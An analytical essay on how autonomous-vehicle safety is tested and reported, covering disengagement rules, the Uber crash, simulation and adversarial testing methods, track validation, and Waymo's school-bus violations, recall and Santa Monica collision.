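The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* justifies the change by saying that companies had to report every deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, which gave no meaningful insight into safety. But the old definition of a disengagement in the *California Code of Regulations* covered only deactivations that followed a detected failure of the technology or in which safety required the driver to take immediate control. Companies may have interpreted this definition differently, which would itself have made their numbers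 hard to compare.

The new definition has a similar weakness. If a detector works as designed but misses a toddler, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The DMV probably intends companies to report such a case, because its definition includes "degraded" performance and lists software issues among the causes. Whether they do will depend largely on how strictly the DMV enforces the definition.

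Two other monthly reports cover driverless test cars. One lists cars that became immobilised, how long they were stuck and whether remote assistance tried to move them. The other, which also covers cars with safety drivers, lists hard braking, defined as a drop in speed of at least 3 m/s at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second. Companies must record what the car braked for, including "no recognized object", which should help to reveal false alarms. But the braking report covers only roads with limits of 35 mph or more, so it won't include a car that brakes hard for a toddler on a 25 mph residential street.

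*California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that robotaxi companies must still meet separate requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission. The DMV's rules apply only to Levels 3 to 5, so they don't require reports of customers' corrections to Level 2 driver assistance.

### When nobody takes over

A hazard that never occurs during testing can't prompt a takeover. California requires at least 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver before a light vehicle can begin driverless testing. By the 3/m rule, a car could complete those miles without meeting a hazard that occurs, on average, once every 17,000 miles. Uber's fleet had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash, and the design still did not account for people crossing away from crosswalks.

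When a hazard occurs, the human may miss it too. The NTSB analysed video of Uber's operator and found that she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. The last glance began about 6 s before impact, just before the car first detected the pedestrian, and lasted about 5 s. For nearly all of that time, neither she nor the software recognised the danger.

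If an operator looks away a third of the time and failures are equally likely at any moment, about a third of failures will begin while she isn't watching. Many of these will cause no harm and leave no takeover in the log. If the pedestrian had cleared the lane a few seconds earlier, Uber would probably have had no takeover to analyse.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found that people could see much farther than the dashboard video suggests. In the video, the pedestrian becomes visible only about 2 s before impact, when the car was about 39 m away. A driver with a 1.5 s reaction time would have needed about 51 m to stop, so the video alone makes it seem that even an attentive driver could not have stopped in time.

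The NTSB described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a system that usually works. She had completed that route 73 times with the system driving. By then Uber had only one operator in each car, so nobody else was watching the road. Uber had a policy of randomly checking in-car video, but IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the company couldn't show investigators whether or when it had checked for phone use.

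A second automated system can be a better backup than a bored human. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement with its own emergency braking active. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse.

Driverless cars have no safety driver to take over. Their miles are much better evidence of how a car performs alone than supervised miles, but no one is in the driver's seat to flag moments that look wrong. Engineers can still review collisions, hard braking, passengers' complaints and requests for help. A car that passes an undetected toddler without touching her may produce none of these.

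### Remote assistance for rare situations

Koopman argued in 2026 that remote assistants are the best available way to handle rare situations, because companies can't train the software for all of them. People have common sense that the software lacks, and can often work out what to do in a scene they have never encountered. He thinks robotaxis currently need this help to be viable outside very tight operating limits.

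He sets four conditions for remote assistance to be safe. The car has to request help when it needs it. The assistant has to understand the scene, which may mean reviewing what happened earlier, for example to learn whether a person on the ground tripped or was struck. The assistant needs enough time and control to resolve the problem. Finally, the company has to keep assistants' mistakes rare, since a car that requests help with a traffic light can't detect a wrong answer.

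This works best when the car can stop safely and wait, as at a blocked street or beside a construction worker holding a stop sign. It also requires enough staff. Suppose 3,000 cars each need two minutes of help every two hours. On average, 50 assistants will be busy. If a power cut makes half the cars request help at once, those 50 people will need an hour to help them all. Emergency crews may need to reach an assistant at the same time. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, complained that California's draft rules didn't require regular data on whether companies connect these crews within the 30-second limit.

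The main objection is to Koopman's first condition, because over-confident software may not request help when it needs it. He accepts that this problem is far from solved. Engineers can make the car request help at a lower level of uncertainty, but it will then make more needless requests and will still fail to request help when the software is confidently wrong. A company could measure the problem by staging unfamiliar situations on a track and counting how often the car neither handles them nor requests help.

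## Simulation: varying known hazards and searching for new ones

Engineers can look for failures in a simulator by taking a known hazard, such as a child stepping out from between parked cars, and varying its speed, timing and position. They can also have an algorithm search for situations in which the car crashes, including some that nobody would have thought to stage. Both methods cost far less than track tests and can't hurt anyone, but a simulated crash is only useful evidence if the real car would also have crashed.

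### Varying one scene

Suppose a track crew records a child-sized dummy stepping out 15 m ahead of a car doing 25 mph, and the car stops in time. Engineers can then change the car's speed and the distance at which the child appears. With the usual half-second delay and braking at 8 m/s², the car would either stop or hit the child at these speeds:

| Car's speed | Child appears 15 m ahead | 12 m | 10 m | 8 m |
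|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| 20 mph | Stops | Stops | Stops | 11 mph |
| 25 mph | Stops | 11 mph | 16 mph | 21 mph |
| 30 mph | 15 mph | 22 mph | 25 mph | 28 mph |

This table assumes a fixed delay, so the stopping formula is enough to fill it in. A simulator that runs the car's own software can also show how the delay changes. For example, a shorter child may stay hidden longer behind a parked car's bonnet, which gives the detector less time to find her.

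Most changes also alter what the sensors would have received. If engineers move the child a metre to the left, different lidar pulses hit her. If they make her shorter or hide her behind a van instead of a hatchback, the simulator has to redraw part of the scene. The more a version differs from the recording, the more of its sensor data is simulated.

### Waymo's collision-avoidance tests

Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) describe large-scale testing at Waymo, their employer, in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*. The tests cover urgent situations that another road user causes, such as a driver running a red light. Waymo tests sensor failures and other equipment faults separately.

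The team chose the situations by listing combinations of road users, positions and manoeuvres, then removing those that couldn't lead to a conflict or lay outside the operational design domain. They checked the list against US crash databases, dashcam footage and recordings of ordinary drivers. Waymo's driving in San Francisco led to further tests, including a pedestrian breaking out of a crowd and a person jumping from the back of a double-parked truck.

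Most of the simulations begin as recordings from a closed track. According to Waymo, engineers then change the positions or speeds of the other road users so that the car is more likely to need an urgent manoeuvre. They generate the whole scene by computer if staging it would be too dangerous or impractical.

Waymo compares its car with a model of a human driver who is sober, awake and always looking at the danger. Waymo (2022) acknowledges that no real driver is this consistent. The model's reaction time is

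t = a + b·r

where r is how long the danger takes to become apparent, and a and b come from data on human drivers who had their eyes on the road. A child who leaps out has a small r, so the model reacts to her sooner than to a car drifting gradually out of its lane. Waymo uses a lower value of a for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles, which makes those tests stricter.

Kusano and colleagues explain that the simulator tests braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever turns out best. This gives the model driver another advantage over a human.

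To pass, Waymo's software has to roughly match or beat the model in each group of similar situations, on both the number of collisions and the number likely to cause serious injury. A collision with an adult pedestrian counts as a serious-injury event if the chance of serious injury is at least 10%. The threshold for a child is lower, at 1.5%, because the injury estimates don't account for age.

Before Waymo began driverless rides in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, it ran more than 13,000 simulated scenarios in 35 groups. Of these scenarios, 48% involved pedestrians or cyclists. The software met the criteria, but the paper doesn't give the number of collisions in each group, so outsiders can't tell by how much it met them.

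The library of scenarios was also incomplete. The team reviewed 419 conflicts from road testing in which a safety driver had taken over and a simulation predicted a collision. The library didn't cover 106 of them, or 25%, and 46 of these involved vehicles leaving driveways or parking spaces in unexpected ways. Waymo added the missing situations. The conflicts were common enough for a test fleet to encounter, so the library had probably missed a larger share of rarer ones.

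Waymo prefers a fixed library for comparing one software version with the next. But if engineers also use the same 13,000 scenarios often to try out changes during development, the software may improve more on those scenarios than on the road. Waymo uses other simulations to look for unknown hazards.

The comparison still requires judgement. In one group of tests with crossing pedestrians, a new software version had more simulated collisions than the old one. The old version braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. The team considered the new behaviour more cautious and made no further changes, since the software still met the criteria.

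The change also affected when the model driver began to react, which suggests that the model starts from the Waymo car's path and speed. If so, it would be hard to tell from the test that a car approaches parked vehicles too fast, because the model driver would be going just as fast. Waymo used the same kind of model for its claim about how an attentive human would have done in the Santa Monica crash.

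The best-known comparison with this model comes from a separate Waymo study of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, over ten years. Researchers reconstructed the crashes and put the simulated Waymo car in place of the driver responding to someone else's mistake. The Waymo car prevented a collision in 12 of the 16 conflicts (75%), and the model driver did so in 10 (62.5%).

A difference of two crashes could easily be due to chance, so Waymo's conclusion that its car "consistently exceeded" the benchmark is too strong. With only 16 cases, the car's true success rate in crashes like these could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 93%. The result is stronger evidence that the car can avoid many crashes that killed people than that it outperforms an attentive human.

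### Algorithms that search for failures

An adversarial search describes each scene as a list of numbers and looks for the numbers that lead to a crash. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, used one to test a driver-assistance system that warns of pedestrians but doesn't brake. They varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and starting position. The search worked roughly like this:

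1. Simulate ten scenes.
2. Score each by how close the car came to the pedestrian, in distance and in time, and how close she came to the area where the system should issue a warning.
3. Mix the numbers from the most dangerous scenes and change some of them slightly at random.
4. Simulate the new scenes, and repeat until 150 minutes have passed.

They ran the search 40 times and kept ten scenes from each run. In all 400 scenes, the car either came within 1 m of the pedestrian or was at most half a second from hitting her. The system failed to detect her in 229 of them.

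The search deliberately moved towards scenes in which the system failed, so the 57% figure is not an estimate of how many pedestrians the system misses. A more effective search would have found a higher percentage for the same system. Like a track test, the search also doesn't measure how often cars encounter each scene on the road.

These results can still be useful for repairs. If the search finds that a car hits children who pause halfway across the road, engineers can investigate the cause without knowing how often children do this. They do, however, need that frequency to decide which failure to fix first and whether the car is safe enough to deploy.

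### Turning simulated crashes into a crash rate

Importance sampling, which the Michigan study used to estimate Autoware's crash rate, also makes dangerous events more common in simulation than on the road. It corrects for this by weighting each crash by P/q, where P is the trip's probability in real traffic and q is its probability in the simulator. The estimated crash rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of simulated trips.

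Suppose a child runs in front of the car on one real trip in 100,000, the car hits her 20% of the time, and it never crashes otherwise. The true rate is one crash per 500,000 trips. In the simulator, engineers make a child run out on half the trips, so each crash has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002.

In 1,000 simulated trips, the car will encounter about 500 children and hit about 100 of them, so the uncorrected crash rate is 10%. Weighting each crash by 0.00002 gives a corrected rate of 100 × 0.00002/1,000 = 0.000002, or one crash per 500,000 trips, which matches the true rate. An estimate from 1,000 trips will usually be within about 19% of the true rate. Without importance sampling, engineers would need about 56 million simulated trips for the same precision.

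The method depends on P, which engineers have to get from outside the simulator. If children run out ten times as often as the engineers assumed, the true rate of those crashes is ten times the estimate, and running more simulations won't reveal the error. Engineers usually base P on recorded driving, which has the least information about the rarest hazards.

The estimate can also miss a whole kind of failure. Suppose a toddler is lying in the lane on one trip in a million, and the car always hits her. This raises the true rate from two crashes per million trips to three. If the simulator includes this hazard at the same rate, a run of 1,000 trips will almost certainly not contain it. The estimate will stay at two per million and seem just as precise as before. If a toddler did appear, that one crash would have a weight of 1 and raise the estimate about 500-fold.

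### Training simulated traffic to cause crashes

Choosing which events to make common is much harder when several vehicles are moving at once. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used a neural network to control up to eight vehicles around the car under test. Every tenth of a second, each vehicle could change lanes to the left or right or choose one of 31 rates of acceleration or braking. With eight vehicles, there are about 1.4 trillion combinations at each step, and very few lead to a crash.

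They trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a reward. Here, it earned a reward for making the car under test crash. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress because crashes were so rare that almost none of the training data helped the network learn how to cause one. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) still describes scarce rewards as a common problem in reinforcement learning for driving.

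Dense reinforcement learning removes the moments with no real danger of a crash in the next second or so and joins the rest together. In this experiment, it discarded 80.5% of the trips completely and 99.3% of all time steps, and the network then learned to cause crashes from what remained.

By itself, this is another adversarial search. To estimate a crash rate, Feng and colleagues changed the reward so that the network learned to make the weighted estimate as precise as possible. Most simulated vehicles drove like the humans in recorded traffic. The network chose when one of them should do something dangerous and with what probability, which let the researchers calculate a weight for every crash.

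They compared this with ordinary simulated traffic on 400 m trips along a two-lane highway:

| | Ordinary simulated traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Trips simulated | 234 million | 3.15 million |
| Crash rate before weighting | 1 in 6.3 million | 1 in 312 |
| Approximate number of crashes | 37 | 10,000 |
| Trips needed to estimate the rate to within 30% | 190 million | 91,000 |

After weighting, the crash rate in the trained traffic matched the rate in ordinary simulated traffic, and measuring it took about 2,100 times fewer trips. Feng and colleagues report that testing was between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster across all their experiments.

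They call the estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they equal the crash rate in the ordinary simulated traffic. Whether they also equal the rate on a real highway depends on how realistic that traffic is. The method can save a great deal of computing, but it can't estimate the danger from a hazard that the simulated traffic leaves out. This highway test involved only vehicles, so its crash rate doesn't count collisions with toddlers or fallen ladders.

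### Generated sensor worlds

For a conventional simulator, engineers and artists build 3D models of streets, vehicles and people, and the software calculates what each sensor would receive. A search algorithm can put a model child anywhere on the street, but it can't add a mattress unless someone has modeled one.

A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to generate entire driving scenes. Engineers give it a short recording or a written description, and it generates the next moment of sensor data. The car's software then decides how to steer and brake, and the model uses that decision to generate the following moment. Because the view changes with the car's actions, engineers can test whether the car would stop, which they can't do by adding a synthetic child to a fixed recording.

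Waymo introduced a world model in 2026. Engineers can use these models to simulate situations that a fleet is very unlikely to have recorded, such as an elephant in a residential street.

The car's response to a generated elephant is hard to interpret, because the world model may have learned from plenty of video of elephants but probably not from lidar recordings of them. The car might stop because of a lidar echo that a real elephant wouldn't produce, or fail to stop because the camera images and the lidar data don't match. Its response to a generated toddler lying 50 m away is even harder to interpret, because she takes up so little of the sensor data that a tiny error could determine whether the car detects her.

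Kusano and colleagues found that the fidelity of the sensor data strongly affected how well Waymo's system performed. They advised anyone relying heavily on synthetic scenes to check the simulated sensors against real ones. Waymo was already generating a growing share of its new scenarios by computer in 2022, so this check has become more important.

Engineers could check how well a world model simulates hazards it has never seen by testing it on one the fleet has already recorded, such as deer. They would remove every deer from the model's training data, have it generate deer from written descriptions, and compare how far away the car's software detects the generated and real animals. Similar distances would make results for other unseen animals more believable, but would still be weak evidence about small children on the ground.

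### Whether simulated failures happen on a track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested simulated failures on a real track. They used lidar scans and tens of thousands of photographs to make a detailed digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. In their scene, a car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian crossed the road, hesitated and then walked on. They varied when she set off, how far she walked before hesitating and how long she waited.

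They simulated 1,294 versions and counted a version as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other. About 2% were unsafe. They chose seven versions for the track: two unsafe, two clearly safe, and three that were safe but similar to unsafe ones. The real car ran Apollo 3.5, an open-source automated driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, and a dummy on a moving platform represented the pedestrian.

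| Result in the simulator | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 |
| Safe | 15 | 1 |

On the track, 62.5% of the runs predicted to be unsafe in simulation were unsafe, and 93.3% of those predicted to be safe were safe. With so few runs, the first figure could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 91%. But if the simulator could not predict failures, the chance of such a large difference between the two groups would be less than 1%.

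The simulator helped the team find five failures in eight track runs (62.5%), including one in which the car hit the dummy. This is a good result for choosing track tests. If 2% of randomly chosen versions were unsafe on the track, eight random runs would have an 85% chance of including no failures.

In the one exception to the 93.3%, the simulated car stayed 5.85 m from the pedestrian, but the real car came within 1.94 m. If one in 15 of all the versions that were safe in the simulator were unsafe in reality, the simulator would have missed about 85 unsafe versions while finding 26. The true number missed is probably lower, because the team deliberately included some safe versions that were close to failures, and none of the five runs of the clearly safe versions was unsafe. Still, a safe result in a simulator is weak evidence if nobody has checked similar cases on a track.

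Fremont and colleagues identified several possible causes of the mismatches:

- Satellite positioning errors meant that the real car didn't always start in the right place.
- The equipment couldn't release the dummy automatically, so someone started a timer when the car moved off and released the dummy by hand.
- The simulated lidar produced fewer points than the real one, and the simulated camera images differed from real ones.
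- Apollo ran on different computers in the car and the simulator, which affected its timing.
- The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator didn't properly model the slight uphill slope.

The track runs also varied widely. In five attempts at one version, the smallest distance between the car and the dummy ranged from 3.4 m to 14.4 m, so some of the disagreement came from inconsistent track runs rather than simulator errors. To reduce this problem, the team measured what had happened in four track runs and simulated each one five times. The simulated paths still differed from the real ones, and from one another, despite identical inputs.

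Recordings from the track helped the team work out why the car had failed. In four of the six unsafe runs, the car kept switching between giving way to the pedestrian dummy and trying to pass it. In another, it predicted that the dummy would walk around the car. In the sixth, the car failed to detect the dummy for at least a second and hit it. More training pictures of pedestrians might have helped with that collision but probably not with the other five failures.

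Eight people took half a day to set up the scene and another half a day to complete about 25 runs. At that rate, running all 1,294 versions once would have taken them about 52 days.

Waymo also checks its simulator on a track before it starts a new driverless service. It stages about 70 of the simulated scenarios with soft dummies, using the same software as in the simulation, and requires the simulator to predict at least as many collisions as happen on the track. This is a sensible safeguard against a simulator that predicts too few collisions, but it compares only totals. A simulator could pass by predicting five collisions when the track produces four, even if they all happen in different scenarios. The crew also can't stage dangerous scenes with ordinary vehicles this way, and conflicts with vehicles made up 52% of the San Francisco and Phoenix tests.

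### When two simulators disagree

After finding their 400 dangerous scenes in PreScan, a commercial simulator, Borg and colleagues ran the same scenes in another simulator, Pro-SiVIC. They also searched for 400 scenes in Pro-SiVIC and ran those in PreScan. They used the same warning system in both and made the two streets as similar as they could. They counted a scene as unsafe if the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian and the system failed to detect her.

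| Where the search found the scene | Unsafe there | Still unsafe in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) |

Of the 151 PreScan failures that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, 106 did so because the car and pedestrian no longer came close to each other. In the other 45, they still came close, but the system detected the pedestrian. In another 38 scenes, the system detected the pedestrian in PreScan but missed her in Pro-SiVIC.

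The cause could be how each simulator moves people and cars, or how it models sensors. The pedestrians also looked different. PreScan's was a man who swung his arms as he ran, and Pro-SiVIC's was a woman who pumped her arms like a sprinter. Borg and colleagues couldn't determine how much each difference mattered. The only clear pattern in both simulators was that the system did badly when the car was going faster than 72 km/h (45 mph).

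They recommend testing in more than one simulator. A failure that occurs in two simulators is more likely to be real, but engineers shouldn't dismiss a failure that occurs in only one, because that simulator may be the more accurate. Two simulators could also agree and both be wrong. If the makers of both had modelled toddlers as small adults, for example, both would draw unrealistic toddlers, and only a comparison with the real world would reveal the error.

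This study and the one at GoMentum are six years old, and simulated sensors have improved since, so the studies' percentages are a poor guide to the simulators that robotaxi companies use today. But the streets in both studies were much simpler than those where robotaxis drive, and errors in modelling how people move would matter even with perfect sensor data.

### Real cars and simulated people

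Mixed-reality testing reduces how much has to be simulated accurately. A real car drives on a real track, and software adds virtual people or vehicles to what the car detects. The car brakes or swerves with its own tyres on a real road surface, and it can fail to avoid a virtual person without hitting anyone.

Feng and colleagues used this method to test a real car running Autoware on a 4 km highway track and at Mcity. They simulated the traffic around it, and their trained network controlled when the simulated vehicles did something dangerous.

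In *Sim-on-Wheels*, Shen, Chandaka and colleagues (2023) added people and objects to a car's camera images while it was driving, much as engineers insert a synthetic child into recorded driving. The test car was a small electric vehicle with a top speed of 25 mph.

The researchers tested two driving systems of their own. One had separate steps for detection, tracking, prediction and planning, and the other had learned when to brake by imitating human drivers. These were their collision rates:

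| Situation | Separate steps | Learned by imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Object in the road | 0% | 33% |
| Another road user running a red light | 0% | 33% |
| Pedestrian crossing in full view | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Pedestrian emerging from behind something | 96% | 58% |

The system with separate steps did well unless something hid the pedestrian. It then had too little time to react, and the texture of the walls that hid her also made it miss some detections. A human who drove the car while watching the altered video on a screen hit the hidden pedestrian in 8% of trials, so most collisions with hidden pedestrians were avoidable.

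The imitation system often braked too late. Shen and colleagues had seldom seen late braking when they checked the system on recorded data, and they suspected that delays in the real car were partly responsible. A test that ignored those delays could have made the system look much safer than it was.

They also compared how the car responded to real obstacles and to virtual copies in the same positions. The system with separate steps stopped without a collision in both cases, but the car's final position differed by about 1.1 m on average. That difference doesn't matter if the car stops 5 m short of a virtual child, but if it stops only half a metre short, engineers can't tell whether it would have hit a real one.

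Adding the virtual people also delayed the car's response by 0.07 to 0.1 s, which is enough to turn a stop just short of a child into a collision. The delay makes the car look worse than it is, so it is more likely to cause a false alarm than to hide a failure.

These collision rates don't apply to commercial robotaxis. Both systems were research prototypes that relied on a stereo camera, and one was designed to drive at only 2 m/s (4.5 mph). To test a robotaxi the same way, engineers would have to add matching lidar and radar echoes within a few hundredths of a second.

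Mixed reality works well for testing whether a car brakes hard and early enough once it has detected a child. It's much less suitable for testing whether the car would detect a real toddler lying in the road, because software generates all the sensor data for the simulated child. A physical dummy at least reflects real light and laser pulses.

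## Showing that a found failure has been fixed

After engineers find a failure, they change the software and test the car again. If the car now stops for a dummy it used to hit, they know it can handle that scene. But it may still hit a real child, and the change may have made it worse at something else. Waymo updated its software after its cars illegally passed school buses, and took corrective action after they drove into freeway construction zones, but both kinds of incident happened again.

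### What a repair has to show

Suppose a child dummy comes out from between two parked cars, and a car hits it in 5 of 20 runs. To show that a software change has fixed the fault, engineers need four kinds of evidence:

- The car passes the original test.
- It passes new versions of the test that the engineers didn't use while making the repair.
- It does no worse in other situations.
- Its record on the road agrees with the test results.

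If the car completes another 20 runs of the original test without a collision, the repair has probably helped. If the repair had made no difference, the chance of all five collisions falling in the first 20 of the 40 runs would be only about 2%. But the failure rate could still be as high as 14%, as it could after any 20 runs without a collision.

New versions of the test might use a taller dummy, a different coat or another street. If the car hits the dummy in none of 100 runs of the original test but in 15 of 100 runs of the new versions, the fix is mostly specific to the original scene and the car still has the fault.

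Engineers run regression tests, which repeat scenes that earlier software handled correctly, to check that the repair hasn't made anything else worse. These tests need to include scenes in which the car should keep going, in case the repair works only by making the car brake more readily, even for shadows. If a new version fixes 30 of 13,000 scenarios and breaks 30 others, the total number of failures stays the same, so engineers have to compare the results scenario by scenario.

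Engineers can quickly confirm a fix from road data only if cars meet the situation often. Waymo's chief safety officer wrote in January 2026 that the company's cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week (Blad, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026). At 3,000 encounters a week, one week without a violation would put the failure rate below about 1 in 1,000. Cars so rarely meet a toddler lying in the lane that engineers have to rely on staged and simulated tests for that case.

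### Repairs that fit only the replica

Engineers often repair a detector by adding recordings of the failure to its training data. If those recordings all show one dummy on one track, the network may learn to recognise the dummy's blue jeans, the platform under its feet or the colour of the tarmac instead of the shape of a child. The car could then pass the original test every time and still miss children. A hand-written rule can have the same weakness. If the test used a 2 m gap between the parked cars and engineers make the car slow down for any gap under 3 m, it will still drive too fast past a 3.5 m gap.

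To detect this, the team keeps some cases out of training and uses them only for testing. These held-out tests estimate how well the car will drive in scenes it hasn't trained on. Regression tests can't estimate this, because engineers know those scenes and have often adjusted the software to pass them.

The team should set aside whole scenes for testing rather than single images. At ten images a second, consecutive images of a dummy are nearly identical, so a detector trained on every other image has in effect been trained on the rest. A good held-out test also uses a different dummy on a different street.

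Engineers can make a held-out test unreliable without training on it, by using it to choose among repairs. Suppose they try 20 repairs, all of which leave the failure rate at 10%, and test each one on 20 held-out runs. Each repair has a 12% chance of finishing its runs without a collision, but there is a 93% chance that at least one will. If the engineers pick that one, its clean record is due to luck. They should test the chosen repair again on cases that weren't used to choose it, preferably ones that another team controls.

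Holding cases back for testing is difficult when there are few of them. If a company has only ten recordings of a child lying in the road, keeping five for testing leaves only five for training, and passing all five tests would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%. Staging helps because a track crew can make more cases.

### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around one, and NHTSA opened an investigation the following month (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Atlanta's schools counted six violations between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

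Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded more violations. In a letter to Waymo, the city's school district listed 19 since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week (Austin ISD, 2025). In one, a Waymo car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place, although Waymo didn't finish updating its fleet until 17 November.

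The district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked whether the company had stopped or planned to. Waymo refused to suspend service, as Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different makers. Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo later called the session a "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions" in a statement published in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026). If Waymo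 trained its software on these recordings, it would need to test the software with other buses, on real streets with traffic and children.

Waymo filed its recall on 10 December. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company described cars that stopped, or began to stop, for a bus and then set off again too soon. The software is designed to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. According to a passage quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, it could classify a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and make it drive on. Training on more pictures of buses would not fix that fault, because the software had already recognised the bus.

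The recall covered software released from 20 August until just before 5 November 2025. Atlanta's count began in May, so any violations before 20 August probably had another cause.

Waymo claimed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). But FOX 7 Austin listed further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, and gave a total of 24. Blad later reported 23. Atlanta's count had reached nine by late January.

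The violation on 12 January shows how a car can still fail even if a repair works. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The recall describes a different fault, in which the car moves off because it calculates that it is in the way, so a test for that fault would not have caught this violation. NTSB has not determined the probable cause.

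Another violation followed two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route. By then Austin had recorded about six violations in the roughly five weeks of school since the letter that listed 19. At the earlier rate, the district would have expected seven or eight, with about a 38% chance of six or fewer. The count is therefore consistent with no improvement, though Waymo may have driven more miles in Austin by then.

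Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune that "the Waymos were not learning". He had told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of drivers cited in the first semester didn't receive a second citation. The comparison is unfair to Waymo in one respect, since a fleet passes far more buses than one motorist does. But Waymo can correct every car at once, which nobody can do with human drivers.

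Human drivers passed buses far more often in total. The district had issued more than 7,000 citations, and on 12 January five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car. To test Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers, someone would have to divide each group's total by the number of times that group met a stopped bus.

*NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (Talk 1370, 2026) reports that NTSB added a violation on 25 March to its investigation of Waymo vehicles illegally passing school buses in Austin. In November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo had finished installing the remedy.

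That is surprising, because Austin and Atlanta had recorded about 25 violations by 20 November 2025, and the later ones described here come to only about ten. Either NHTSA knows of many more, or it isn't counting all of the early ones.

Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. If true, this is much better evidence than anything the company offered in December. At 1.5 violations a week, Austin alone would have recorded about 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November. If it recorded none, the rate is probably below one every seven school weeks, provided that the district kept filming and issuing citations as before. But a citation requires a camera and a police decision, so violations involving buses without cameras may go unrecorded. NHTSA can check by asking Waymo to search its own recordings for stopped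 school buses.

### Whether Waymo's car was too fast in Santa Monica

A Waymo car struck the girl in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the day NTSB opened its school-bus investigation. According to NHTSA (2026), she ran from behind a double-parked SUV within two blocks of an elementary school, with a crossing guard, other children and several double-parked vehicles nearby, but NTSB later found that the SUV was queuing. After the collision, she stood up and walked to the pavement, according to Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026).

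At 8 m/s², braking from about 17 mph (7.6 m/s) to just under 6 mph (2.7 m/s), as Waymo said its car did, takes

(7.6² − 2.7²)/(2 × 8) ≈ 3.2 m

With the usual half-second delay, the car would also have covered 3.8 m before it began to brake, so the girl would have appeared about 7 m ahead. Waymo's model of an attentive human hits her at about 14 mph, which leaves room for only 1.2 m of braking. That corresponds to a delay of about 0.76 s. With the same 7 m of road and other approach speeds, the impact speeds would be:

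| Approach speed | Waymo's car, 0.5 s delay | Attentive human, 0.76 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops | 9 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops | Stops |

A human with slower reactions than the car could therefore have avoided the girl by approaching at about 13 mph. The required speed is still roughly 13 to 14 mph if we assume the car took anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 s to start braking.

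Waymo called the reduction in speed "a demonstration of the material safety benefit" of its system. But Waymo's model of an attentive driver seems to start at the same speed as the car, so the comparison covers only reaction and braking.

In Waymo's favour, 17 mph was already 8 mph below the limit, and a driver can't slow to walking pace for every parked vehicle in a city. But a careful driver here would have had unusually clear warnings and could well have slowed from 17 to 13 mph for 100 m, which would have added about four seconds to the trip.

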